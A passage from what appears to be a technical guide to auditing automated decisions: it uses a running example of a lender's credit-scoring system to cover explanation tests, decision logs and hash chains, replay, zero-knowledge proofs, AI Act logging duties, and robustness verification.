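If the lender has 30 officers review 40 files each, half of them with explanations, there will be 600 decisions with explanations and 600 without. At the system's normal error rate of 2%, each group would include about 12 wrong answers, far too few to compare. If the lender chooses the files so that one answer in four is wrong, each group includes 150. The margin of error on the difference between the rates at which officers reject wrong answers is then about 11 percentage points, and somewhat more because the same officer's decisions tend to be similar. The test could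 detect an increase in the rejection rate from 40% to 55%, but not from 40% to 45%.

A test would need about 1,900 people per group to reliably detect an average benefit as small as Haag's 0.09 standard deviations. Few deployers can run a test that large, but most don't need to, because if an explanation is supposed to work as a safeguard, its effect on wrong answers should be large enough to detect with 30 officers.

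Officers will probably stay more alert when one file in four contains an error than when one in fifty does. The test is therefore likely to understate overreliance in daily work, so the lender should treat a poor result as more informative than a good one.

### Can affected people contest decisions?

Much less is known about explanations given to the people affected by a decision. The experiments above tested people judging a claim, a puzzle or someone else's case. They did not measure whether a refused applicant can find an error in her own file and get it corrected.

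Fraud findings in Michigan provide some indirect evidence. The state later reviewed and reversed roughly 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. The unclear notices may be one reason people didn't appeal, but some never opened theirs, so we can't tell from the figures how many people a better explanation would have helped.

A deployer can measure this directly by extending the acceptance test for notices to a larger group. It could give 200 people a description of an applicant's true circumstances and a refusal letter. Half would get the vague letter and half the detailed one, and in each half, 50 letters would rest on a wrong input. The results might look like this:

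| Letter | Disputed a wrong input | Disputed a correct file |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Detailed | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

In this invented result, only the detailed letter leads to objections worth a loan officer's review, because objections to the vague letter are unrelated to whether the file is wrong. Real applicants may be busier or more intimidated than volunteers, so the deployer should also track how many refused applicants object and how often they are right.

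### Tested accuracy or explanations?

If explanations do so little to improve decisions, regulators could require proof of accuracy instead. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel favour validation where explanation isn't feasible, and say validation also gives regulators an objective standard. Explanations can also create an illusion of understanding. The two scholars cite others' research on an explainable AI (XAI) "halo effect", in which a misleading explanation leads people to trust advice without verifying it. They consider an understandable system unsuitable for high-stakes use if it hasn't been fully validated, but think a validated, opaque one may be acceptable with safeguards.

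The experiments strengthen this argument as it applies to caseworkers. An explanation that costs money to produce and makes staff more willing to accept errors is worse than no explanation.

The argument is weaker for affected people, because average accuracy doesn't help someone whose own data are wrong. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede that when a flawed credit-scoring system relies on incomplete or biased data, people can't identify or challenge the problem without an explanation. They say this about unreliable systems, but it is just as true of reliable ones. With 98% accuracy, the invented lender's system would pass most validation tests and still refuse the applicant because of a stranger's missed payment.

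The applicant can expose the mistake because she knows whether she ever had an account with Nordtel, and neither the system nor the loan officer has that information. The car buyers had no private information to compare with the explanation, so the disappointing results for advisers don't settle whether explanations help applicants.

A defender of validation could reply that such corrections are few. Suppose 400 of the lender's 2,000 wrong decisions a year are refusals based on wrong data. If 60% of these applicants spot the error in a good notice and half of those object, the lender can correct 120 decisions. Raising the system's accuracy from 98% to 98.5% would prevent 500 errors a year, so on a simple count, money spent on accuracy does more good.

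But the 500 might not include anyone whose file is wrong, because a better formula still uses whatever data it receives. Once the system can produce the inputs and the deciding reason, listing them in a notice takes little extra work. The lender should therefore have to both prove the formula's accuracy and send applicants a usable explanation. If the explanation shown to loan officers fails its test, the lender can remove it from their screens but should still send applicants the notice.

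## Specifying a decision log that an auditor can rely on

The lender can tell an applicant that Nordtel reported her missed payment only if the system recorded where that entry came from. A decision log has to serve an auditor as well as the applicant. One simple way to test the log is to have a competent outsider reconstruct a decision from a year ago using only the records. The outsider must be able to find out what information the system had, which rule it applied, what the applicant was told and what any employee did.

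### Which fields the log needs

| The auditor's question | What the log must record |
|---|---|
| What did the system know? | Every input as received, and the values the model actually used |
| Where did that come from? | The source of each input and when the system retrieved it |
| Which rule applied? | Version of the model, its settings, instructions and threshold |
| What was the result? | Output, score, and confidence if the system estimates it |
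| What did the applicant learn? | Full text of the explanation and the time it went out |
| Did anything look doubtful? | Alerts from the monitor, and confirmation that it was running |
| What did employees do? | Who opened the case, for how long, what they changed and why |
| When did it happen? | Time of each step, with the time zone |

Developers often log only the values the model used. But software usually converts data before it reaches the model, for instance by multiplying monthly pay by 12, and an auditor can't spot a conversion error without the original figure.

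The row on employees is also easy to neglect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or oversight that nobody actually carried out. If the log shows that an officer had a file open for only nine seconds before confirming a refusal, the auditor can tell that the confirmation is weak evidence of a proper review.

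The list will need additions. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft international standard on AI logging, acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The contract should therefore let the buyer add fields later at an agreed price.

### Reconstructing one refusal

Here is a complete entry for the applicant with the stranger's missed payment:

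| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and case | Entry 70,411, case C-48213 |
| Time of decision | 14 September 2026, 09:32:07 UTC |
| Inputs as received | Form: born 1988, monthly pay €3,333.33, at address since August 2023. Credit report: one missed payment in May 2026, Nordtel account ending 4417, customer born 1961 |
| Sources | Application form, submitted 09:31:40; credit report R-90127, retrieved 09:32:05; copies of both stored |
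| Inputs as used | Income 4.0, missed payments 1, years at address 3 |
| Version | Formula 3.2, weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, threshold 2.0 |
| Output | Score 1.8, refused; the formula gives no confidence estimate |
| Explanation | Full text of the letter stored; a separate entry records when it went out |
| Monitor | Version 1.4 running, no alert |
| Human action | None before the decision |

A year later, the auditor starts with the conversions. Twelve months' pay comes to €40,000, and August 2023 is three full years before the decision, so both values are right. The score is 0.5 × 4.0 − 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, which is below 2.0, so the system followed its formula, and the letter gives the missed payment as a reason. Then the auditor compares the two birth years and sees that the credit report describes somebody else. If the log had contained only the inputs as used, the auditor would have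 confirmed the refusal as correct.

Later events go in new entries, because nobody may edit an old one. In this case, entry 75,068 records that the applicant objected, and that loan officer 17 spent 11 minutes on the file, removed the missed payment, recalculated the score as 2.6 and approved the loan.

An operator can measure reconstructability as the share of decisions with complete records. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) uses this measure for TRACE, a design for robots' decision software. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. For example, when a simulated warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, the log recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

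Temel reports that 98.1% of decisions were reconstructable in 500 simulated cycles, but also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make it 95.4%. The higher figure is the average of five scenario scores, some of which, such as 96.6% of 100 cycles, can't be counts of whole decisions. More importantly, Temel programmed the faults into the simulation, including a 2% chance of cutting off the reason, so the result largely reflects those settings. The measure also checks only whether the fields are present. TRACE offers a useful definition, but a buyer still needs someone to try reconstructing real decisions.

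### Additional records for AI agents

Suppose the lender hands the work to an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps. The agent requests the credit report, looks up the employer, checks the lending policy and drafts the letter. The auditor now needs a record of every step, because a mistake in any of them can determine the result.

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that developers of agents should log inputs, each use of a tool with its parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The logged reasoning should include rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent. Deployers should protect the log and set up alerts on it. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the records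 consistent across agents and organisations.

The parameters can reveal the cause of an error. If the log shows that the agent requested the credit report by name alone, without a date of birth, the auditor can see how a stranger's missed payment got into the file and which other cases to check. The log needs a copy of each retrieved document, not just a link, because a document such as the lending policy may have changed by the time of the audit. The agent's written reasoning is also worth storing, but only as a lead, because it often omits factors that influenced the language model's output.

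The log must also distinguish the agent from the people it works for. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, in which an agent has its own identity and proves that it is acting on someone's behalf. Without a separate identity, the agent's action could be logged under the name of a loan officer who never saw the case.

### Detecting changes with a chain of hashes

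An operator that loses a dispute over its records has a motive to change them. A hash function makes changes detectable by turning any text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for that text but completely different if the text is altered even slightly. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier entry.

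In a toy version, each fingerprint is the last three digits of 41 × (previous fingerprint + 10 × score), with 0 as the previous fingerprint for the first entry. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first score from 1.8 to 1.5 to make the refusal look less marginal.

| Entry | Score | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 738 | 615 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 324 | 281 |
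| 3 | 2.1 | 145 | 382 |

The change alters every later fingerprint. A real system hashes the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. Unlike the toy rule, such a function is designed to make it practically impossible to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

The chain alone doesn't stop the operator from changing an entry and recalculating all the fingerprints after it. So the operator has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the auditor, regularly, say every evening. If the auditor received 145 one evening and a year later calculates 382 from the log up to that evening, someone has changed the log since. The operator can still alter an entry unnoticed before that day's fingerprint goes out, but sending fingerprints hourly would shorten this window.

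A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written. The refusal based on a stranger's missed payment would still have a valid hash. The chain also can't show that the system failed to write an entry, so the auditor needs a count from another source. If the credit agency billed the lender for 100,000 reports and the log contains 99,940 decisions, 60 cases need an explanation. The log should also record when an expected step doesn't happen, such as a letter that fails to go out within a day. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft European standard on AI logging, includes such non-events in its definition of an event.

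### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can follow when courts accept an operator's records as correct. When Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and in many cases prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some of them went to prison.

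Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster on trial therefore had to find a fault in a system whose detailed records the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

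In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Tamper evidence could have exposed later changes to stored transactions, but it would also have preserved a shortfall that a bug had created. The subpostmasters needed the detailed data, a list of known faults, a record of who had made each remote change, and a rule that the Post Office must prove its figures. A buyer can write all four into a contract. Under the rule on proof, an operator that can't produce the entry behind a disputed decision has to decide the case again without relying on the old result.

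### Replaying a decision

In a replay, the auditor runs the logged inputs through the logged version of the system and compares the result with the logged output. For the lender's formula, the two must match exactly. If the log contains 1.8 and the replay gives 2.1, either the log is wrong or a different version made the decision. To make a more complex model replayable, the provider has to archive the conversion software, program libraries and any reference tables along with the model.

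Rerunning a language model can give a different answer even when the log is accurate. Many systems pick each word partly at random, so they can produce "refuse" on one run and "approve" on the next. Switching off the randomness helps but doesn't guarantee a match, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps four digits calculates 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1000 if it adds from left to right, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. A server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change everything after it.

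The provider may also have replaced the model, or a tool may return different data than it did a year ago. To replay the decision fairly, the auditor uses the stored tool results and documents instead of fetching new ones, and runs the case many times. If the model refuses the applicant in 19 of 20 runs, the logged refusal is typical of the system. If it refuses in 11 of 20, the log may still be accurate, but the outcome depended largely on chance, and a lender should not decide loans that way.

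### Confirming a result without revealing the model

An auditor may need to check a model that the provider refuses to disclose. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can convince the auditor that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the secret values in it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how to build such proofs into the routine auditing of AI systems. They write the statement as

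C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x the public input, y the public output and w the secret. In the lender's case, x would be the three inputs, y the refusal and w the weights.

1. When the buyer approves the model, the provider hands over a fingerprint of the weights mixed with a random number. This commits the provider to those weights without revealing them.
2. For an audited decision, the provider rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form.
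3. The provider encodes all the intermediate results as a polynomial, a kind of mathematical curve, and commits to that as well.
4. The auditor's software checks the curve at a few random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of this kind can likewise meet at only a limited number of points. A false calculation therefore almost certainly fails at a point chosen at random from an enormous range. Extra random terms hide the weights.

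A valid proof confirms that the approved model produced this output from this input. Similar proofs can verify an audit result, such as the model's accuracy on an agreed set of test cases. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently in tests than on the road. Proofs about live decisions guard against this kind of deception by showing that customers get the model the auditor approved.

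They don't show that the model is good or that its inputs are true, so the refusal based on a stranger's missed payment would pass. The lender's weights can also leak through logged scores, just as they can through scores in a refusal letter, so a proof would protect the weights only if the auditor saw refusals and approvals without scores.

Proofs take a lot of computing, and Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge auditing most suitable for audits on demand, not for every decision in a busy system. IMMACULATE takes less computing because it proves only a random sample of decisions and binds the rest into a hash chain. If the sample is 1% and the provider secretly uses another model for 300 decisions, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a small lender, hiring an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and inspects the formula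 will usually cost less than either method. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when the provider can't let any outsider see the model.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires less than the stranger's test. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The log has to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

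Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text the Future of Life Institute publishes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). Providers that are financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for 10 years, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out, so once the logs are deleted, an auditor could have a full description of the system but no record of its decisions.

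Six months is too short for many disputes, such as CK's in Austria, which lasted years. The draft European logging standard has a better principle for irreversible harm, which is to keep the log until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A lender could likewise keep each entry for as long as the applicant can sue, and longer if a dispute is under way.

The two draft standards should eventually make Article 12 more concrete. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act. By June the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. Both were still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish the European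 standard on 30 May 2027 and the European adoption of the international one on 14 June 2027. That leaves about six months before the logging duty starts to apply to credit scoring.

After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only then is a provider that follows the standard presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first such listing for the AI Act, announced on 19 October 2026, was for a standard on quality management, not logging.

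A buyer shouldn't wait for the standards to specify which fields to log. In the European draft, traceability means that an authority or the provider can verify that the system ran in its approved version and within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without recording enough to reconstruct a particular refusal. The first edition may also keep known gaps, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies drafting the AI Act's standards, adopted a temporary measure to skip the final vote when the consultation goes well. If they skip the vote, they address the comments only in the next version.

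### Privacy, storage and access

A log detailed enough to reconstruct decisions exposes applicants' personal data if it is stolen. The lender's log contains the income, birth year and debts of 100,000 applicants a year. Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what Article 12's purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. The codes are a good idea, but a log limited to those purposes might leave out the credit report an applicant needs to prove a mistake. It is better to keep what an applicant would need to contest the decision and omit the rest, such as individual purchases on a bank statement when the formula uses only income.

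Removing an old entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so the lender can store personal data separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the data and leaves the fingerprint. If the data were only a birth year, someone could easily recover it from the fingerprint by trying every year, so the system should add a long random number to the data before hashing and delete that number along with the data.

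Storage costs rarely justify gaps in a log like the lender's. Even with 2 MB of stored documents per application, the lender needs only 200 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Robots need far more storage. Temel estimates 2 to 5 KB per decision at ten decisions a second, or more than 30 million GB over six months for a fleet of 100,000. Compression might reduce this to between 2 and 5 million GB. Temel also proposes keeping full detail for only 24 hours unless the system flags the decision. An investigator who learned of an unflagged error a week later would then have only a summary.

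Access should follow each reader's task:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own entries, including copies of the source documents |
| Loan officer | Cases assigned to that officer |
| Auditor or regulator | Any entry, the archived versions and the list of known faults |
| Provider | Coded inputs and outputs, for finding faults |
| Anyone | No right to edit or delete before the retention period ends |

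The system should also log who reads an entry. Bengio and colleagues note that logs are a target for attackers because they can contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters.

### Contract clauses and a sampling audit

The lender's contract could include these clauses:

> The system will write a log entry with the agreed fields before each decision takes effect. If it cannot write the entry, it will pass the case to an employee. Corrections will be new entries. The provider will send the log's latest fingerprint to the buyer's auditor every day. The provider will archive every version of the system, with everything needed to replay a decision, for as long as the buyer keeps the log. It will give the auditor any requested entry within five working days, with the list of known faults and a record of all remote access. The provider may not refuse the auditor on grounds of trade secrecy. If the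 entry for a disputed decision is missing or does not support the result, the buyer may treat the decision as void, and the provider will pay for a new one.

Once a year, the auditor tests the log on a random sample of decisions. The sample should come from a list that the provider doesn't control, such as the credit agency's invoices, because a sample from the log can't include decisions that were never logged. Someone who has never worked with the system then tries to reconstruct each decision, replays it, and compares the letter with the stored reasons. At ten minutes per case, 300 cases take 50 hours.

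If 1% of the lender's entries were defective, a sample of 300 would include at least one defective entry about 95% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1,000 of the year's 100,000 entries are defective. Finding three would be consistent with roughly 200 to 2,900 defective entries. The auditor should then find out what the three have in common before drawing a larger sample.

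Since about 2% of the lender's decisions are wrong, the 300 cases will include about six wrong ones, and the auditor will notice only those where the error is visible in the stored documents. The auditor should therefore add 50 cases that a loan officer later reversed, and check whether the original entry contained enough information to show the mistake. If the entry contained the two birth years, a program could have compared them before the letter went out.

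## Asking for proof of robustness and judging it

A decision log shows how a system handled past cases. Before the lender buys a system, it also needs to know what will happen when an applicant words a letter unusually or a scanner misreads a payslip. Most providers will say their system is robust, but nobody can check that until the provider specifies what may change and what has to stay the same.

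### Writing a claim that someone can check

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what", meaning the performance that has to remain stable, from "robustness to what", meaning the changes the system has to withstand. In a contract this comes down to which changes, how large, which decision must stay the same, and how often. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applicants' documents and its three-term formula to decide. It could ask for these commitments:

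| Change | Size | What must stay the same | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant rewords the covering letter | Any wording that two loan officers agree states the same facts | Approval or refusal | At least 99.9% of letters |
| Scanner misreads income | Up to €500 either way | Approval or refusal, if the score is more than 0.025 from the threshold | Always |
| Lender enters a new region | Applicants from that region only | Error rate of at most 2.5% | Over a random sample of 2,000 files |

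The commitment on income can be proved from the lender's formula, without testing. In that formula, €500 counts as 0.05 and income has a weight of 0.5, so a misreading of up to €500 changes any applicant's score by at most 0.025. Proofs are much harder to get for more complex models.

The contract should also list changes that must alter the decision, because a system that refuses everyone would pass a test of stability alone. For example, removing the stranger's missed payment must turn the refusal at 1.8 into an approval at 2.6.

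### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the provider rewords 3,000 letters and no decision changes. Let p be the unknown share of all such rewordings that would change a decision. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, all 3,000 trials would pass only about 5% of the time. Passing all of them is therefore fairly good evidence that p is below 0.1%.

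In general, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The log audit used this rule when a sample of 300 entries with no defects suggested a defect rate below 1%. Likewise, 3,000 letters without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, which could still mean 100 changed decisions a year for the lender.

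Some reports use a stricter version. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives the limit for a two-sided interval, which works out to about 3.7/n at 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean cases support a limit no lower than about 0.12%. Either version is fine as long as the contract specifies which one applies.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the provider needs roughly 4,750 cases to support a limit of 0.1%. It can't fix the fault and rerun the same letters, because the fix adapts the system to them. The buyer should also ask how many batches the provider ran. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% completes a batch of 3,000 without failure one time in 20, so a provider that runs 14 batches has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch to show.

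The trials also have to be independent. Rewording each of 30 letters a hundred times produces 3,000 trials, but the buyer may learn little from them about a 31st letter. The same problem appears in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2026 study of whether language models send people to the right level of care. With the default instructions, the models recognised emergencies every time, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.2% to 100%. An interval of that width fits about 200 answers, but all of them concerned the same two emergency cases.

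### Rewording and new hospitals

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. In the care-seeking study, the researchers also tried two sets of instructions modelled on how people reason. One raised the share of correct answers on self-care cases from 13.4% to 29.8%. But with the new sets, 1% and 2% of answers wrongly advised that an emergency was not an emergency. Differences that small could be chance. Still, with the same models and cases, a promise of "no missed emergencies" would have held under the original instructions and failed under both new sets.

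A patient's wording can also affect a model's recommendation. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how language models and physicians judged whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed further medical resources. The researchers varied the patient's gender and the tone of the description but kept the clinical situation the same. The models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did. Buyers should also compare models with professionals, to see how much variation is normal when the facts stay the same.

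A small drop in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), changes in sentence structure reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and BioBERT from 98–99% to 94–95%, so the error rate at least doubled. Both models are old, and current systems may do better.

Moving a model to a new site can hurt its performance more than rewording its input. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that in a test at a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis. Guessing would give 50%.

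Developers often don't run such tests. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, covers 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. In 136 of them, the reviewers could not identify any independent test data. Only 21 used data from another place, institution or patient group, and none included a separate test on data from a later period. Several of the models tested on outside data performed worse on it.

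*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends reporting results for each site as well as the pooled average. If a tool is right in 96% of cases at four hospitals and 76% at a fifth of the same size, the average is 92%, but the fifth hospital needs to know its own figure before it signs a contract. Testing at several sites has become more common in some fields. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes recent ECG models that developers tested on up to 11 outside datasets, and reports that the drop in performance varied a lot between institutions. Even a good result at the buyer's own site covers only the period of the test, so the buyer also needs monitoring to catch later changes.

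### Proving that a decision can't change

Random tests often miss failures that someone could find by searching for them. If an applicant can keep rewording a letter until the system approves it, a low average failure rate offers little protection. Withstanding known attacks doesn't prove that a system is robust either. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had withstood the known ones.

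Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The most common property is local robustness. A system f is locally robust at an input x, for changes of size ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which each value differs from x by at most ε

The range contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to check them all at once. The simplest way is to pass intervals, rather than single numbers, through the network. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2a − b + 0.5), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 in the case being checked, and both may vary by 0.1, then a runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3.

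- The lowest result combines the smallest a with the largest b: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0.
- The highest combines the largest a with the smallest b: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6.

Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the system approves whenever this number exceeds 0.9, these two sums prove that no change within the range can turn the approval into a refusal.

### Why bounds loosen and how verifiers tighten them

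Suppose the network also has a second neuron, ReLU(a − b + 0.5), which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and its output is the first neuron minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. But b and the 0.5 cancel out, so the output equals a, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the computed range is five times as wide as the true range.

The error arises because the first neuron reaches its minimum at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, while the second reaches its maximum at a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. No single input does both. Each further layer can add more such impossible combinations, so the bounds usually get looser with depth. If the system approves when the output exceeds 0.25, the decision is safe, but a lower bound of 0 isn't enough to prove it.

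A branch-and-bound verifier splits the range into pieces and computes bounds for each one:

| a | b | Bounds on the output | Proved above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | No |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | No |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Yes |

The verifier sets aside the two proved pieces and splits each of the others into four again. All eight new pieces have a lower bound of at least 0.3, which completes the proof.

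With 20 inputs, halving each range once produces more than a million pieces. Verifiers for larger networks therefore also split on neurons, treating the case where a ReLU passes its number on separately from the case where it outputs zero. The best ones also start from tighter bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example, subtracting the second formula from the first leaves a, which immediately gives the range 0.4 to 0.6. The formulas become approximate when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, and splitting on that neuron removes the approximation.

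A provider can also train a network to be easy to verify. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that plain interval bounds, which can be quite weak for general networks, become tight with suitable training. It is therefore better for a buyer to ask for proofs before the provider trains the model.

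### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

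A success rate of 94% doesn't mean that a verifier will settle 94% of a buyer's cases. The people who submit the problems choose the networks, the properties and the time limits, partly to keep the problems solvable. These four sets give an idea of the range:

| Network | Size | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Do ten safety properties hold? |
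| Sentence classifier | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | Does every point in a box around reworded sentences get the right class? |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Does the class stay the same if every value in the image moves by up to 1/255? |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Does the class stay the same when between one and all of the pixels change? |

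Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. These two were made unusually shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. In the sentence classifier, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

One set of problems came from image classifiers that their developer had trained specifically for verification. On small photos with ten possible classes, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per value would alter the result. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the winning verifier ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks across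 the six classifiers, and a buyer should count those cases as unproved.

Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and 955 from the one that came last. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after only sampling the network's outputs, a method its developer describes as unsound. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a property that only just holds in the verifier's calculation may fail in use. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs of their positive answers. For now, a buyer can ask for the same result from two unrelated verifiers.

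### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for classifiers of any size because it treats the model as a black box. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the majority answer can't change within the radius

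R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.99 that number is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.16.

The formula comes from working out how quickly the majority could disappear as the input moves. Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter show that the worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the move. In that case, moving the input a distance d reduces the agreement from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 leaves at least 63% agreement, but a move of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, where the majority can flip.

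The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in the units of the input. For images with values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.0 would allow one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. The lender's inputs have mixed units, so a radius of 1.16 would allow a change of €11,600 in income, 1.16 years at an address or 1.16 missed payments. But an extra missed payment should be able to change the decision, so the provider would have to rescale each input first. Adding noise also makes little sense for inputs that are always whole numbers, such as missed payments.

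The provider also can't know p exactly. It has to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. At that level of confidence, σ = 0.5 gives these radii:

| Noisy copies that agree | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 0.67 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

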